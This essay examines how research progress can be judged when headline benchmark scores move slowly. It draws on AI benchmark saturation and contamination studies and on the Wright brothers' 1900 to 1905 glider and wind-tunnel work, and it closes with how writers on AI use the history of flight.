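# How progress in foundational research is measured when headline benchmarks improve slowly

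## What a benchmark score measures and what counts as a foundational advance

In many fields, outsiders judge research progress by a single number. For early aviation it was the distance flown, for cancer research it is the death rate, and for artificial intelligence (AI) it is usually a score on a well-known test. If the number barely changes for years, the research may have stalled, or researchers may be learning things that later results will depend on. The number can also improve while they learn very little. How much it shows about progress therefore depends on what it measures and how it relates to the research.

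A *headline benchmark* is the one public number by which people commonly judge a field's progress. For a competitive swimmer, it might be the time over 100 metres. Scores from different years can be compared fairly only on a *fixed task*, one whose data, rules and scoring stay the same. For the swimmer, that means the same pool length and kind of start. A *foundational advance* is a new method, explanation or measured fact that many later results depend on, whether or not it raises a score immediately. A swimmer who learns to breathe to the side may well be slower for a month, but most later gains will depend on it. An *intermediate measure* is a quantity that must improve before the headline benchmark can. For a swimmer whose arms already turn as fast as they can, one such measure is the distance covered with each stroke.

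In AI, a benchmark is a standard package of data, tasks and a scoring rule. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a proxy, because researchers cannot test a system on every input it will meet. They test it on a sample and hope the sample is representative. Few people need a program that sorts pictures into exactly the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but researchers cared about ImageNet scores because they took high scores as evidence of a wider ability to handle images.

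Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, compares a benchmark score to a laboratory instrument that responds to some things and misses others. Qiu writes the score as S(F; B, Π, T, C), where F is the method under test, B is the benchmark's construction, Π is the evaluation protocol, T is the tuning and C is the resources allowed. Leaderboards usually show only S and F, but a rise in S from one year to the next may come from a better method, more tuning or a larger computer.

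### Three things people mean by progress

Qiu uses this point to distinguish three kinds of progress. *Benchmark progress* is a better score under a fixed dataset and protocol. *Method progress* is a better technique under stated conditions. *Problem progress* is a better understanding of, or solution to, the problem people actually have, across the range of conditions in which it arises.

A higher benchmark score is some evidence of a better method, but a team can also raise its score by adding training data or tuning longer against the same test. Image-restoration papers report accuracy in decibels, and a gain of 0.1 decibels can come from careful work or from a lucky choice of training schedule.

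Method progress can also leave the real problem no closer to a solution. Qiu's main example is super-resolution, the task of producing a sharp image from a coarse one. In the usual tests, a sharp photograph is shrunk by a known formula and the program must recover the original. In a real camera, the lens blurs the scene, the sensor samples it at too few points, and noise and in-camera processing degrade the image further. A program may therefore become the best at undoing the formula and still do poorly on coarse images from a real camera. Tests of low-light enhancement often have the same defect, because they use well-exposed photographs that have been artificially darkened. These still contain shadow detail that a camera in a dark room would never have recorded. Making the program larger does not fix this, because the best possible answer to the artificial task differs from the best possible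 answer to the real one. Conversely, a method that scores slightly lower may bring the real problem closer to a solution if it copes with unfamiliar cameras or marks which details it has guessed.

Qiu sorts researchers' claims into five levels, from lowest to highest: that a system got a certain score, that it beat named rivals under matched conditions, that the new idea caused the gain, that the gain holds up on independent tests, and that the gain has helped with the real task. Each level needs new evidence, and a leaderboard normally supports at most the lowest two.

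Image restoration suits this scheme because the physics of cameras describes the real problem independently of any benchmark. AI as a whole has no such description. David Chapman, who worked in the field in the 1980s, argued in a 2018 essay on the website Meaningness, *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, that AI has always borrowed its criteria of progress from at least six fields: science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle. Scientists want new truths and explanations, engineers want solutions that work within stated limits of cost and reliability, and mathematicians want proofs. AI took its sense of which questions are interesting from philosophy, and its aim of making something useful and impressive out of a badly specified problem from design. Spectacle means demonstrations that excite an audience into action. Because these criteria have no common scale, two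 researchers can agree on every fact about a new system and still disagree about whether the field has advanced.

Chapman's objection to benchmark scores comes from the scientific criterion. In the essay's caricature, a typical paper applies some type of program to some type of task and gets "Z% correct". Without a hypothesis to test, that figure is an isolated fact, like the size of a squid someone caught today. Raising the score slightly to Z% is engineering progress if people want that particular task done. It is scientific progress only if researchers know where the improvement came from. To find out, they would have to vary both the program and the task systematically, which is too much work for most single projects.

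In the essay, Chapman doubted that machine learning was on the path to general-purpose machines and expected it to produce something more like a stream of useful appliances. That part of the essay has held up poorly. Eight years later, Nguyen described systems that solve research-level mathematics problems. They came from a field that improves its systems largely by optimizing scores, with only limited understanding of why the methods work. A field can evidently make a lot of progress this way, but the scores have been much less useful for predicting where a system will fail. Nguyen also recalls, for example, language models ranking 9.11 above 9.9.

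### Why a score can stay flat

A *threshold effect* occurs when a headline benchmark stays nearly flat until an underlying quantity passes some level, and then rises quickly. Arithmetic alone can produce one. If a task needs ten steps in a row, each succeeding with probability *p*, and the score counts a task only if all ten steps succeed, the expected score is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance that one step succeeds (*p*) | Chance that all ten succeed (*p*¹⁰) | Steps in a row at even odds |
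|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | about 3 |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | about 7 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | about 14 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | about 69 |

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 makes each step far more reliable but adds less than 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, an improvement half as large, adds 49. A team that raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 and ran 100 tasks before and after would most likely record no successes either time. Because points on a test have no natural unit, a reader can't tell from the score alone that the first few points reflect the larger improvement.

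The table's last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). Raising *p* from 0.95 to 0.99 looks like the last small gain of a research programme when only single steps are scored, but it makes the feasible task about five times as long.

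Both calculations assume that steps are independent and that a system never repairs its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested how language models depart from these assumptions by giving each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then a series of words, and asking it to keep a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total in fewer than half the trials. The error rate per step also rose as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards, but models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Since *p* changes during a real task, the formula is best taken as an illustration of why thresholds arise.

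Some thresholds come from the scoring rule. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that this explains many of the sudden jumps in ability reported as language models grew. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the evidence that all-or-nothing accuracy jumps at a certain model size, while the probability the model gives to the correct text improves smoothly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a threshold that the scoring rule does not explain. On two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marking with the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and with a standard measure of error in such probabilities. Performance still began to improve only after the model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain point. Marking each step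 separately would reveal early gains in the ten-step task, but finer marking revealed none on these exams. Some writers on AI expect that it would also reveal no early gains toward general intelligence, because a system missing one component may show almost none of the full ability.

Practical value can also have a threshold, even when ability grows smoothly. In the economic model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a firm gains nothing from better AI until the AI is good enough for the firm to use in at least one step of its work.

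A *lag* is the time between a foundational advance and its effect on the headline benchmark. It can be long even when the advance is sound, because something the advance depends on is not ready. Chapman traces today's neural networks to a 1943 mathematical model of the neuron. Nguyen notes that early systems of this type had mixed success, and that the large gains depended on faster hardware and large datasets. Researchers also improved the methods during the intervening decades. Anyone who judged the approach by its early results would have rated it poorly.

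*Saturation* is the more familiar case, in which a score stops rising because it is near the highest value the test allows. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a 2026 study for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined how common saturation is. They chose 60 text-based benchmarks for language models from 61 reports by AI developers and from widely cited papers. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, and the analysis used 14 of these, such as the benchmark's age and whether its test questions were public. To measure saturation, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error to get a value R. Their index is exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart and near 0 when the gap is wide.

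On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), including 14 that reached 0.9. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Those with private test questions were not visibly less saturated, but there were only four of them, too few to settle the matter.

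The figure of 29 is uncertain for two reasons. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from *stagnation*, in which the top models bunch together well below the ceiling, but their index takes the best observed score as the ceiling and so cannot separate the two. Stagnation can end. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI, where the top models stopped bunching together after a change in model design. The index also treats a test as much smaller than it is, because it uses the square root of the number of questions. If the best model scores 90% on a 500-question test and the fifth-best scores 85%, the index counts about 22 questions and gives 0.77, which is "high". Counting all 500 gives 0.003, which is "very low". When the researchers used the full number of questions across their whole sample, the ranking of benchmarks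 stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of them kept their category.

The highest achievable score on a test may also be below 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) concerns a set of 500 real software faults that models must repair. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers audited 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly automatic checks that rejected correct repairs. These roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the test, so a model that solves problems honestly can in practice score only about 84%. Much of the apparent slowdown was therefore due to the test.

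A score will also stay flat if the benchmark's task can't make use of the advance. Some researchers have approached super-resolution by taking several frames in quick succession. Hand tremor shifts each frame slightly, so together the frames contain detail that no single frame holds. This addresses the underlying problem, that one coarse image carries too little information. But the standard tests supply only one shrunken image per question, so the technique can't be applied to them.

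Finally, there may be a real lack of progress. Chapman's example is the AI of the 1950s to the 1980s, which tried to explain knowledge and reasoning through explicit symbols and rules. Researchers didn't test its theories severely for decades, and when they did, nearly all the theories proved false. The programme collapsed around 1990. Its supporters could have claimed a threshold or a lag almost to the end, as can the supporters of any stalled field, so neither claim should count for much by itself. A claimed threshold can be checked when somebody names the underlying quantity and shows it rising, while a claimed lag needs an account of what is missing and when it might arrive. If the intermediate measures are flat as well, the case for a stall is much stronger. Qiu adds that when several quite different methods fail under the same conditions, the trouble probably lies in how researchers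 have framed the problem or in the information available to them. Such failures often go unpublished, though, so outsiders may be slow to learn of them.

### Rising scores without an advance

A rising score can also be mistaken for an advance. *Gaming* means raising a score with methods that exploit the particular test and do not carry over to the problem it represents. This can happen without bad faith. Qiu points out that when hundreds of groups tune their systems against one test and publish whatever scores best, the surviving methods gradually fit that test's peculiarities. Programs can also find shortcuts that nobody intended. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognized cows much more readily on grass than on a beach because they had learned to rely on the background as well as the animal.

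The software test shows how hard it is to detect gaming from outside. Its 500 problems come from public code that developers also use as training data, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged almost impossible. One required a setting whose name the problem description never mentioned, and in its written reasoning the model produced that name from memory of the software's later history. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the test, and the whole six-month rise in scores was 6 points. The problems behind that rise may not be the same 31, but the comparison suggests how much of a late gain could come from memory.

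OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, in February 2026. It later reported that the leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July the company withdrew the recommendation after an audit of that benchmark too. The Stack's article *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that OpenAI considered almost 30% of the tasks broken. The models very probably did improve, but with that many faulty tasks, the 57-point rise doesn't show by how much.

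## The Wright brothers' gliders and wind tunnel, 1900 to 1905

Early aviation made no progress between 1896 and 1902 on its headline benchmark, distance flown. Yet by the end of that period Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, had solved most of the problems between gliding and powered flight. The key year in the story, which writers on AI often retell, is 1901, when the brothers glided more than 300 feet but came home discouraged.

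### Two schools of flying

Orville and Wilbur Wright began reading seriously about flight after the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they describe two schools of experimenters. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, and the inventor Hiram Maxim concentrated on engines, while Lilienthal and the American engineer Octave Chanute built gliders. The Wrights preferred gliding, partly because they saw little sense in mounting costly machinery on "wings which no one knew how to manage".

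The engine builders still had some impressive results. The National Park Service's history *What Dreams We Have* reports that the French engineer Clément Ader hopped 185 feet in a steam-powered machine in 1890, at a height of eight inches. That was farther than the Wrights' first powered flight 13 years later. Maxim's four-ton biplane rose a few inches off its rails in 1894 and crashed. On 6 May 1896, Langley's uncrewed, steam-driven model made two flights, the longer of which covered more than half a mile, a distance the Wrights did not match until 1904.

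A steam-powered model like Langley's only has to stay upright in calm air until its steam runs out, and it carries no pilot who must steer it or survive the landing. Langley still believed that a larger version could carry a man, and the government granted him $25,000 to try, with the possibility of another $25,000. The Wrights had run into the problem of size as boys, when they built increasingly large copies of a toy helicopter and found that the biggest flew worst. They did not yet know that a machine twice as large in each dimension needs eight times the power.

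Langley's full-size machine fell into the Potomac River on both its launches in 1903. The second failure came only nine days before the Wrights' first powered flights, according to American Heritage. Later accounts mostly blame the launching gear or a weak frame, so the failures don't show whether a pilot could have controlled the machine in the air. Langley's distance record, set seven years before these launches, hadn't settled that question either.

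### Longer glides and a third of the lift

The Wrights thought the main obstacle was lack of practice. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), a talk to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur Wright estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, despite some 2,000 glides. The brothers wanted to practise by the hour. They planned a glider with enough lift for a steady sea wind to hold it up like a kite, with the pilot on board and a rope in place of an engine. The pilot would balance it with wires that twisted the wings, so that one end met the air at a steeper angle than the other and lifted more.

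The controls worked well in their first season, 1900, on the coast of North Carolina, but the lift was poor. According to Lilienthal's published tables, the glider should have carried a man in a 21-mile-an-hour wind with its wings tilted 3° to the airflow. It needed a wind of about 25 miles an hour and a tilt of nearly 20°. Such winds were rare on clear days, so the brothers got about two minutes of practice instead of the hours they had expected. For 1901 they nearly doubled the wing area, from 165 to 308 square feet, and deepened the wings' curve to match the one Lilienthal had used for his tables.

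At first the new glider was hard to keep level. To find out why, the brothers took off one of its two wings and flew that wing as a kite. In a light wind it pulled upward on its cord, but as the wind strengthened and the wing levelled out, it pulled downward. The point where the lift acted had moved backward, but they had designed the controls assuming it would keep moving forward. They drew the ribs down with wires to make the wings' curve shallower, and soon made glides of 366 and 389 feet.

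Chanute, who was watching, assured the brothers that they had outdone all their predecessors in control and in weight carried per horsepower. Their glides were not the longest, since a few of Lilienthal's had exceeded 1,000 feet. The Wrights called the season "far from encouraging". They had expected a 17-mile-an-hour wind to support the glider and its pilot, 240 pounds in all, at an angle of 3°, but it would not support even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds. Wilbur put the lift at "scarcely one-third" of the calculated amount. When he twisted the wings to turn one way, the glider sometimes swung the other way.

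Chanute compared the 1901 glider with earlier machines, and by that standard the year's results were excellent. But the brothers, who compared it with their own calculations, concluded that the figures used to design every flying machine so far were unreliable, and that all designers, themselves included, were "groping in the dark".

In 1901 Wilbur made a famous prediction about when people would fly, but accounts of its wording differ. In a 1908 speech, quoted in Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, he said he had told Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for 50 years". The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* reports that he said it would not happen in their lifetime, and that Orville remembered him saying not in a thousand years. If he did say 50 years, one of the two best-informed people in the field was wrong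 by a factor of about 25. The 1908 speech and Orville's version are both recollections, however, and Wilbur was more hopeful in Chicago in September 1901, when he said that a 6-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds would probably be enough to drive a man-carrying machine, and that such an engine was "entirely practicable". His pessimism was probably real but didn't last long.

### The error in the lift equation

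Designers of the time predicted lift with an equation that NASA gives, in its educational pages on the Wrights, as

L = *k* × V² × A × *c*

Here L is the lift in pounds, V is the speed of the air over the wing in miles per hour, and A is the wing's area in square feet. The pressure coefficient *k* is the force in pounds that a one-mile-an-hour wind exerts on a one-square-foot flat plate facing it squarely. Engineers called it Smeaton's coefficient, after the 18th-century engineer John Smeaton. The lift coefficient *c* is the wing's lift as a fraction of the force on a flat plate of the same area, and it depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind.

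The Wrights used Smeaton's value for *k*, 0.005, and took *c* from Lilienthal's table, where it was 0.545 at 3°. For the 1901 glider in a 17-mile-an-hour wind, the equation gives 0.005 × 289 × 308 × 0.545, or about 243 pounds, just enough to lift the glider and pilot.

In his Chicago talk, Wilbur suggested four reasons for the shortfall. The wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, Smeaton's coefficient was at least 20% too large, Lilienthal's 0.545 was nearly 50% too large, and each of the two wings disturbed the air around the other. Because lift depends on the square of the speed, the gauge error alone would account for the loss of about a quarter of the predicted lift. The first three errors together would reduce lift to roughly 40% of the prediction, and interference between the wings could explain the rest of the shortfall. His four causes together accounted for about the right total, but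 he misjudged how much each contributed. He couldn't work out their shares from the total lift alone, because a larger error in one could offset a smaller error in another.

Within weeks Wilbur had changed his mind about how much of the error came from Smeaton's value. He told Chanute in a letter of 6 October 1901 that he had looked up Langley's measurements and that they were only about two-thirds of Smeaton's value. The U.S. Weather Bureau and another experimenter had obtained similar results, so Wilbur settled on 0.0033 for the coefficient. The correct figure had been in print for years, and Langley, a leading member of the rival school, had measured it. NASA calculates a modern value of 0.00327 from the density of air and the drag of a flat plate.

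According to NASA, the 1901 glider was meant to carry 250 pounds, in a slightly slower wind and at a steeper angle than Wilbur's. Lift is proportional to *k*, so correcting the coefficient from 0.005 to 0.0033 reduces the predicted lift to 165 pounds. The actual lift was about a third of the original prediction, or 83 pounds, so the wrong coefficient explains roughly half of the shortfall.

Most of the rest came from applying Lilienthal's table to wings of a different shape. The 1901 wings were 22 feet across and 7 feet from front to back, and short, deep wings lose lift because air slips around their ends. In early tests, Wilbur found that adding end plates to a square surface to prevent this nearly doubled its lift at small angles. The brothers had also bent their wings sharply near the front edge, while Lilienthal's curve was more even. In a letter of 16 October, Wilbur reported that a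 curve similar to theirs gave only about 0.66 of the lift of a regular one at 5°. When he used this curve and the new coefficient, his results agreed very well with what the brothers had seen in North Carolina. The two corrections reduce NASA's 250 pounds to about 109, before any allowance for interference between the wings.

In early October Wilbur was "absolutely certain" that Lilienthal's table was seriously wrong, but ten days later he thought Lilienthal "very much nearer the truth" than the brothers had supposed. According to NASA, the table was correct for the wing shape Lilienthal had used.

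### Testing wings on a bench

The brothers made these corrections with cheap instruments. The first was a bicycle wheel mounted horizontally in front of a bicycle, with a small curved wing and a flat plate on its rim. By Lilienthal's table, the two should have balanced with the wing at 5°, but they balanced at 18°. The same wind struck both surfaces, so Smeaton's coefficient cancelled out and the result tested only the lift coefficient. The brothers could not measure small angles well while riding through Dayton, so they moved indoors and built a wooden trough with a fan at one end. The final version was six feet long and 16 inches square, with a window on top.

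Inside the tunnel they used two balances, one for lift and one for drag. On the lift balance, the wing pushed on one pair of arms while the wind pressed on a flat plate mounted on another pair of the same length. The harder the wing lifted, the farther the plate's arms swung before the forces balanced, and the sine of the angle they swung through was the lift coefficient. At 30°, for example, the wing's lift was half the force on the plate. The brothers could read the coefficient from the angle without knowing the wind's speed or *k*, the two quantities that had made their outdoor measurements hard to interpret.

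The Wrights cut, hammered and filed their model wings from thin steel. NASA estimates that they ran quick tests on between one and two hundred models in October 1901, then chose about 30 for detailed study. Other counts of the second group are higher, and the brothers themselves wrote of nearly 50, each measured at 19 angles from 0° to 45°. In the detailed tests they changed one feature at a time, such as the depth of the curve, so any difference between two models had to come from that feature. David Chapman's complaint about AI papers was that systematic variation is too much work for most single projects. The Wrights could manage it because they needed only a strip of metal to make a new wing. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*, on a website about the brothers, compares this with their earlier pace of one glider a year, at which a workable design might have taken several lifetimes.

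The brothers found that the pressure on a square plate was greater at 30° to the wind than at 45°, which contradicted everyone who had measured it before. They nearly doubted their own figures, but then tested them with a weather vane made of two plates fixed at 80° to each other. If pressure kept rising with angle, as others had found, the vane would point steadily into the wind. If the brothers' table was right, the wind would push harder on the plate at the smaller angle, and the vane would swing aside until the plates stood at about 30° and 50°. The vane swung aside as they had calculated.

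### The 1902 glider and the powered machines

The 1902 glider's wings were 32 feet across and only 5 feet deep. Their area, 305 square feet, was almost the same as the previous glider's, but they were more than twice as long in proportion to their depth and had a much shallower curve. In September and October 1902 the brothers made nearly 1,000 glides, several longer than 600 feet and some against winds of 36 miles an hour.

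The Wrights also solved the turning problem. The end of the wing that met the air more steeply produced more drag as well as more lift, so it lagged behind and pulled the glider's nose the wrong way. Kochersberger, Ash and colleagues confirmed this behaviour in simulations based on wind-tunnel tests of a full-size replica (*An Evaluation of the Wright 1901 Glider*, 2002). A fixed vertical tail made the problem worse. The brothers then made the tail movable and joined it to the wires that twisted the wings, so that the pilot worked both with a single movement.

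The Wrights also used their wind tunnel tables to design propellers for a powered machine. They had expected to borrow a theory from shipbuilders, but shipbuilders had only rules of thumb. They instead treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral and, after months of argument about how the motions interacted, calculated its shape from the tables. The first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had achieved. The tables count as a foundational advance because both the wings and the propellers depended on them.

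On 17 December 1903 the powered machine made four flights. The first lasted 12 seconds and covered about 120 feet, and the last lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. Distance over the ground was a poor measure of the machine's performance. Orville calculated that the first flight, made into a strong headwind, was equivalent to 540 feet in calm air. That autumn the brothers had also stayed up in their old glider for more than a minute at a time, often hovering over one spot and covering almost no distance.

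In the spring of 1904 the Wrights moved to a field near Dayton and invited the local newspapers. About a dozen journalists came, but the wind was too light, the engine ran badly, and the machine slid off the end of its track without rising. Several reporters returned the next day and saw it travel 60 feet. When they later heard that the Wrights were making flights of several minutes, they took little interest, because airships had already flown for longer and they saw no essential difference between the two. Flight time was a poor benchmark for comparing them, because an airship floats on gas and does not have to perform the airplane's task of getting lift from wings.

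Wilbur told Chanute in a letter of 20 December 1904 that the brothers had made 105 starts that year. On the best flight he described, the machine went almost four times around the field. It still sometimes rolled over sideways in a tight turn, and they did not fully fix this until September 1905. After that the flights lengthened quickly. By October the machine could bank, circle and stay up for half an hour, according to American Heritage.

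| Year | Machine | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1896 | Lilienthal's gliders | more than 1,000 feet |
| 1896 | Langley's steam models, no pilot | more than half a mile |
| 1901 | Wright glider | 389 feet |
| 1902 | Wright glider | more than 600 feet |
| 1903 | Wright powered machine | 852 feet |
| 1904 | Wright powered machine | about 2¾ miles |
| 1905 | Wright powered machine | about 24 miles |

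A new distance record came nearly three years after the tunnel tests. Two pilots flew nonstop across the Atlantic fourteen years after the last flight in the table.

### What an observer could have measured

Wilbur had explained in 1901 why distance would behave like this. A boat that makes 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower, he said, will still make 4 with one horsepower, so shipbuilders could start small and improve. A flying machine that reaches 50 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower needs at least 25 miles an hour to stay up, which takes 500 horsepower. With less power, it stays on the ground. Anyone who wanted to know in 1901 whether powered flight was near therefore had to look at the quantities that determined whether a machine could reach that threshold.

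Engine weight was the easiest measure of progress to follow. Chanute, introducing Wilbur's talk, said that the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years. Wilbur estimated that 6 horsepower from a 100-pound engine would be enough, or nearly 17 pounds per horsepower, so by his reckoning engines were already light enough. But engines had been improving throughout the years in which Maxim and Ader failed, and a forecast based on engine weight alone would have predicted flight too early.

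Lift per unit of drag mattered more, because it determines how steeply a glider descends and how much thrust a powered machine needs. In July 1901, an early glide of more than 300 feet descended at 10°, or about one foot in six. In October 1902, a glide that Wilbur considered a fair test descended at about 7°, or one foot in eight, according to his letter of 22 July 1903. Glides were a rough way to measure this ratio, however. Kochersberger and colleagues found that the replica's lift was at most 3.9 times its drag, or 4.5 times when they allowed for flying close to the ground, whereas the Wrights had reported about 6. They suspect that the wind on the slope, among other things, made the original's ratio appear higher than it was. Wilbur wrote to Chanute on 14 July 1903 that glide records were "far from infallible" even for comparing machines, and pointed out with amusement that the poorest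 machines came out as the best flyers in one of Chanute's own tables.

The gap between prediction and measurement was probably the most informative quantity. In 1901 the brothers' calculations were wrong by a factor of three. By July 1903, Wilbur thought most of the figures in his performance table for the 1902 glider were accurate to within about 10%. In a letter of 18 June 1903, he mentioned that the brothers' methods, when applied to Maxim's machine, fitted a reported speed of 37 miles an hour better than another report of 42. Designers who can calculate what a machine will do before they build it can also work out how much power the next one needs, as the Wrights did. In August 1901, an observer would have seen promising control and adequate engines, but nobody could yet design the wings. By the end of 1902, an observer who knew about the improved predictions and the movable rudder would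 have had good reason to expect powered flight within a few years.

These quantities are much easier to choose now than they were then. In his Chicago talk, after two seasons of poor lift, Wilbur told the engineers that wings and engines were already partly solved and that, once someone had mastered balance and steering, "all other difficulties are of minor importance". Langley could have made a respectable case for his own priorities by citing light engines and the flights of his models, both real achievements. Nobody could be sure that the list was complete, either. The sideways rolls in tight turns appeared only after the brothers began flying circles in 1904.

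Few people could have tracked the right quantities, because the Wrights shared little of their data. Wilbur sent charts to Chanute but would not let him publish how the rudder worked, for fear of losing patents in France and Germany. According to a U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission chronology, Langley had to write to the brothers in October 1902 to ask about their curved surfaces. They still had not published their wind tunnel results in 1908. The public knew about the crashes and the short distances, and the Wrights recalled that people classed would-be flyers with the inventors of perpetual motion. A 1903 *New York Times* editorial, also in Business Jet Traveler's collection of predictions, suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years.

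## How writers on AI use the history of flight

Writers on AI often compare the field to aviation because inventors had a natural example of flight in birds, as AI researchers have one of intelligence in people. Writers have used the comparison to argue that AI researchers should stop imitating humans, that the field lacks one crucial idea, or that it mainly needs bigger computers. Some of these writers get the history of flight partly wrong.

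### Copying the bird

For decades AI's best-known goal was the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer program and tries to tell which is which. If judges can't do this reliably, the program passes. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that AI should give up this goal and based part of their case on flight.

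For centuries, they wrote, inventors tried to build machines that flew like birds, with flapping wings, feathers and even beaks. Progress became fast only when inventors stopped imitating birds and worked on separate functions, such as lift and stability, by any means available. The Turing test returns AI to the goal of imitation, because a machine passes only if nobody can tell it from a human. No aircraft could pass a similar test for flight, because none can land on a branch, but that doesn't mean aviation has failed.

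Blay Whitby, who had compared AI with flight since the 1980s, reached the same conclusion and added that the Wrights succeeded because they were thorough, while their rivals hurried to build aircraft on incomplete theory. Whitby therefore thought it a mistake to assume that anyone could build an intelligent machine without first understanding what intelligence is.

The Turing test also made AI look stalled when used as a headline benchmark. Hayes and Ford pointed out that it gives no credit for partial success, because a player who is unconvincing in 10% of what he says will almost always lose. They quoted a 1994 article in *The Atlantic* that called traditional AI "a backwater at best" because no program could converse convincingly on even one subject.

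The history supports them only in part. The Wrights divided the problem into functions, but they also owed much to birds. Their first lift table came from Otto Lilienthal, whose 1889 book was called *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II* (2018), cites a biography in which Wilbur Wright concluded from watching birds that they roll by changing the angle of their wingtips. The Wrights got the same effect by twisting their wings with wires. So birds were a poor model for the whole machine but a useful source of ideas about steering it. Hayes and Ford partly allow for this, since they say copying made sense while nobody knew which features mattered. Whitby's premise fits the history less well. The Wrights were thorough, but they designed their wings from measured tables, without a theory of why a curved wing lifts.

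### Jumping higher

In June 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* that using chatbots to fool ever more naive people was like pursuing powered flight by jumping ever higher on a pogo stick. Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had fooled 33% of the judges in a competition, and its promoters had announced that it passed the Turing test. When Aaronson asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it said it couldn't choose right now.

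Mind Matters' *Current Artificial Intelligence Research Is Unscientific* later quoted the remark as Aaronson's own, but Aaronson had credited it to the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, whose version has springs instead of a pogo stick. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) imagined an annual prize, founded in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. A man with big springs on his shoes wins the first contest. Nobody can invent the wing within a year, so everyone builds bigger springs for the next contest. After 25 years, the head of the prize committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress. Shieber noted that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had used a similar comparison, climbing trees to reach the moon.

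Shieber was criticizing a real contest, the Loebner Prize, where he had served as a referee in 1991. Its organizer concluded from the day's results that the field had made little progress in the 25 years since ELIZA, a 1960s program that replied by rephrasing users' statements. The winning program's declared topic was "whimsical conversation", so its nonsense could pass for whimsy, and five of the ten judges took it for a human. Three judges mistook a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer.

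Shieber argued that a yearly contest rewards whatever raises the score within a year, and that when the goal lies far beyond current science, the quickest way to raise the score is a trick. So the score can rise without scientific progress, or stay flat despite it. Shieber didn't reject all prizes. The Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1959, worked well because the basic science already existed, and a team won it in 1977. By contrast, nobody ever won the prize a Paris newspaper had once offered for a human-powered flight to Versailles and back, at a time when a flight of one metre could still win an award.

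The imaginary springs have a real counterpart in Clément Ader's hop of 1890, which covered a good distance without solving the problem of control. It is harder to say what was advancing while the score stayed flat. Shieber's answer for the Renaissance includes Leonardo da Vinci's studies of anatomy and birds, but we only know that such studies mattered because human-powered flight eventually succeeded. An observer in 1517 could not have distinguished them from studies that led nowhere.

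### What language models did to these arguments

Language models provide a severe test of both arguments. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in huge collections of mostly human writing, which is a very literal form of imitation, and the models now pass conversational tests. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that a model would find the test harder in Finnish. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, so the model met the preset standard for passing.

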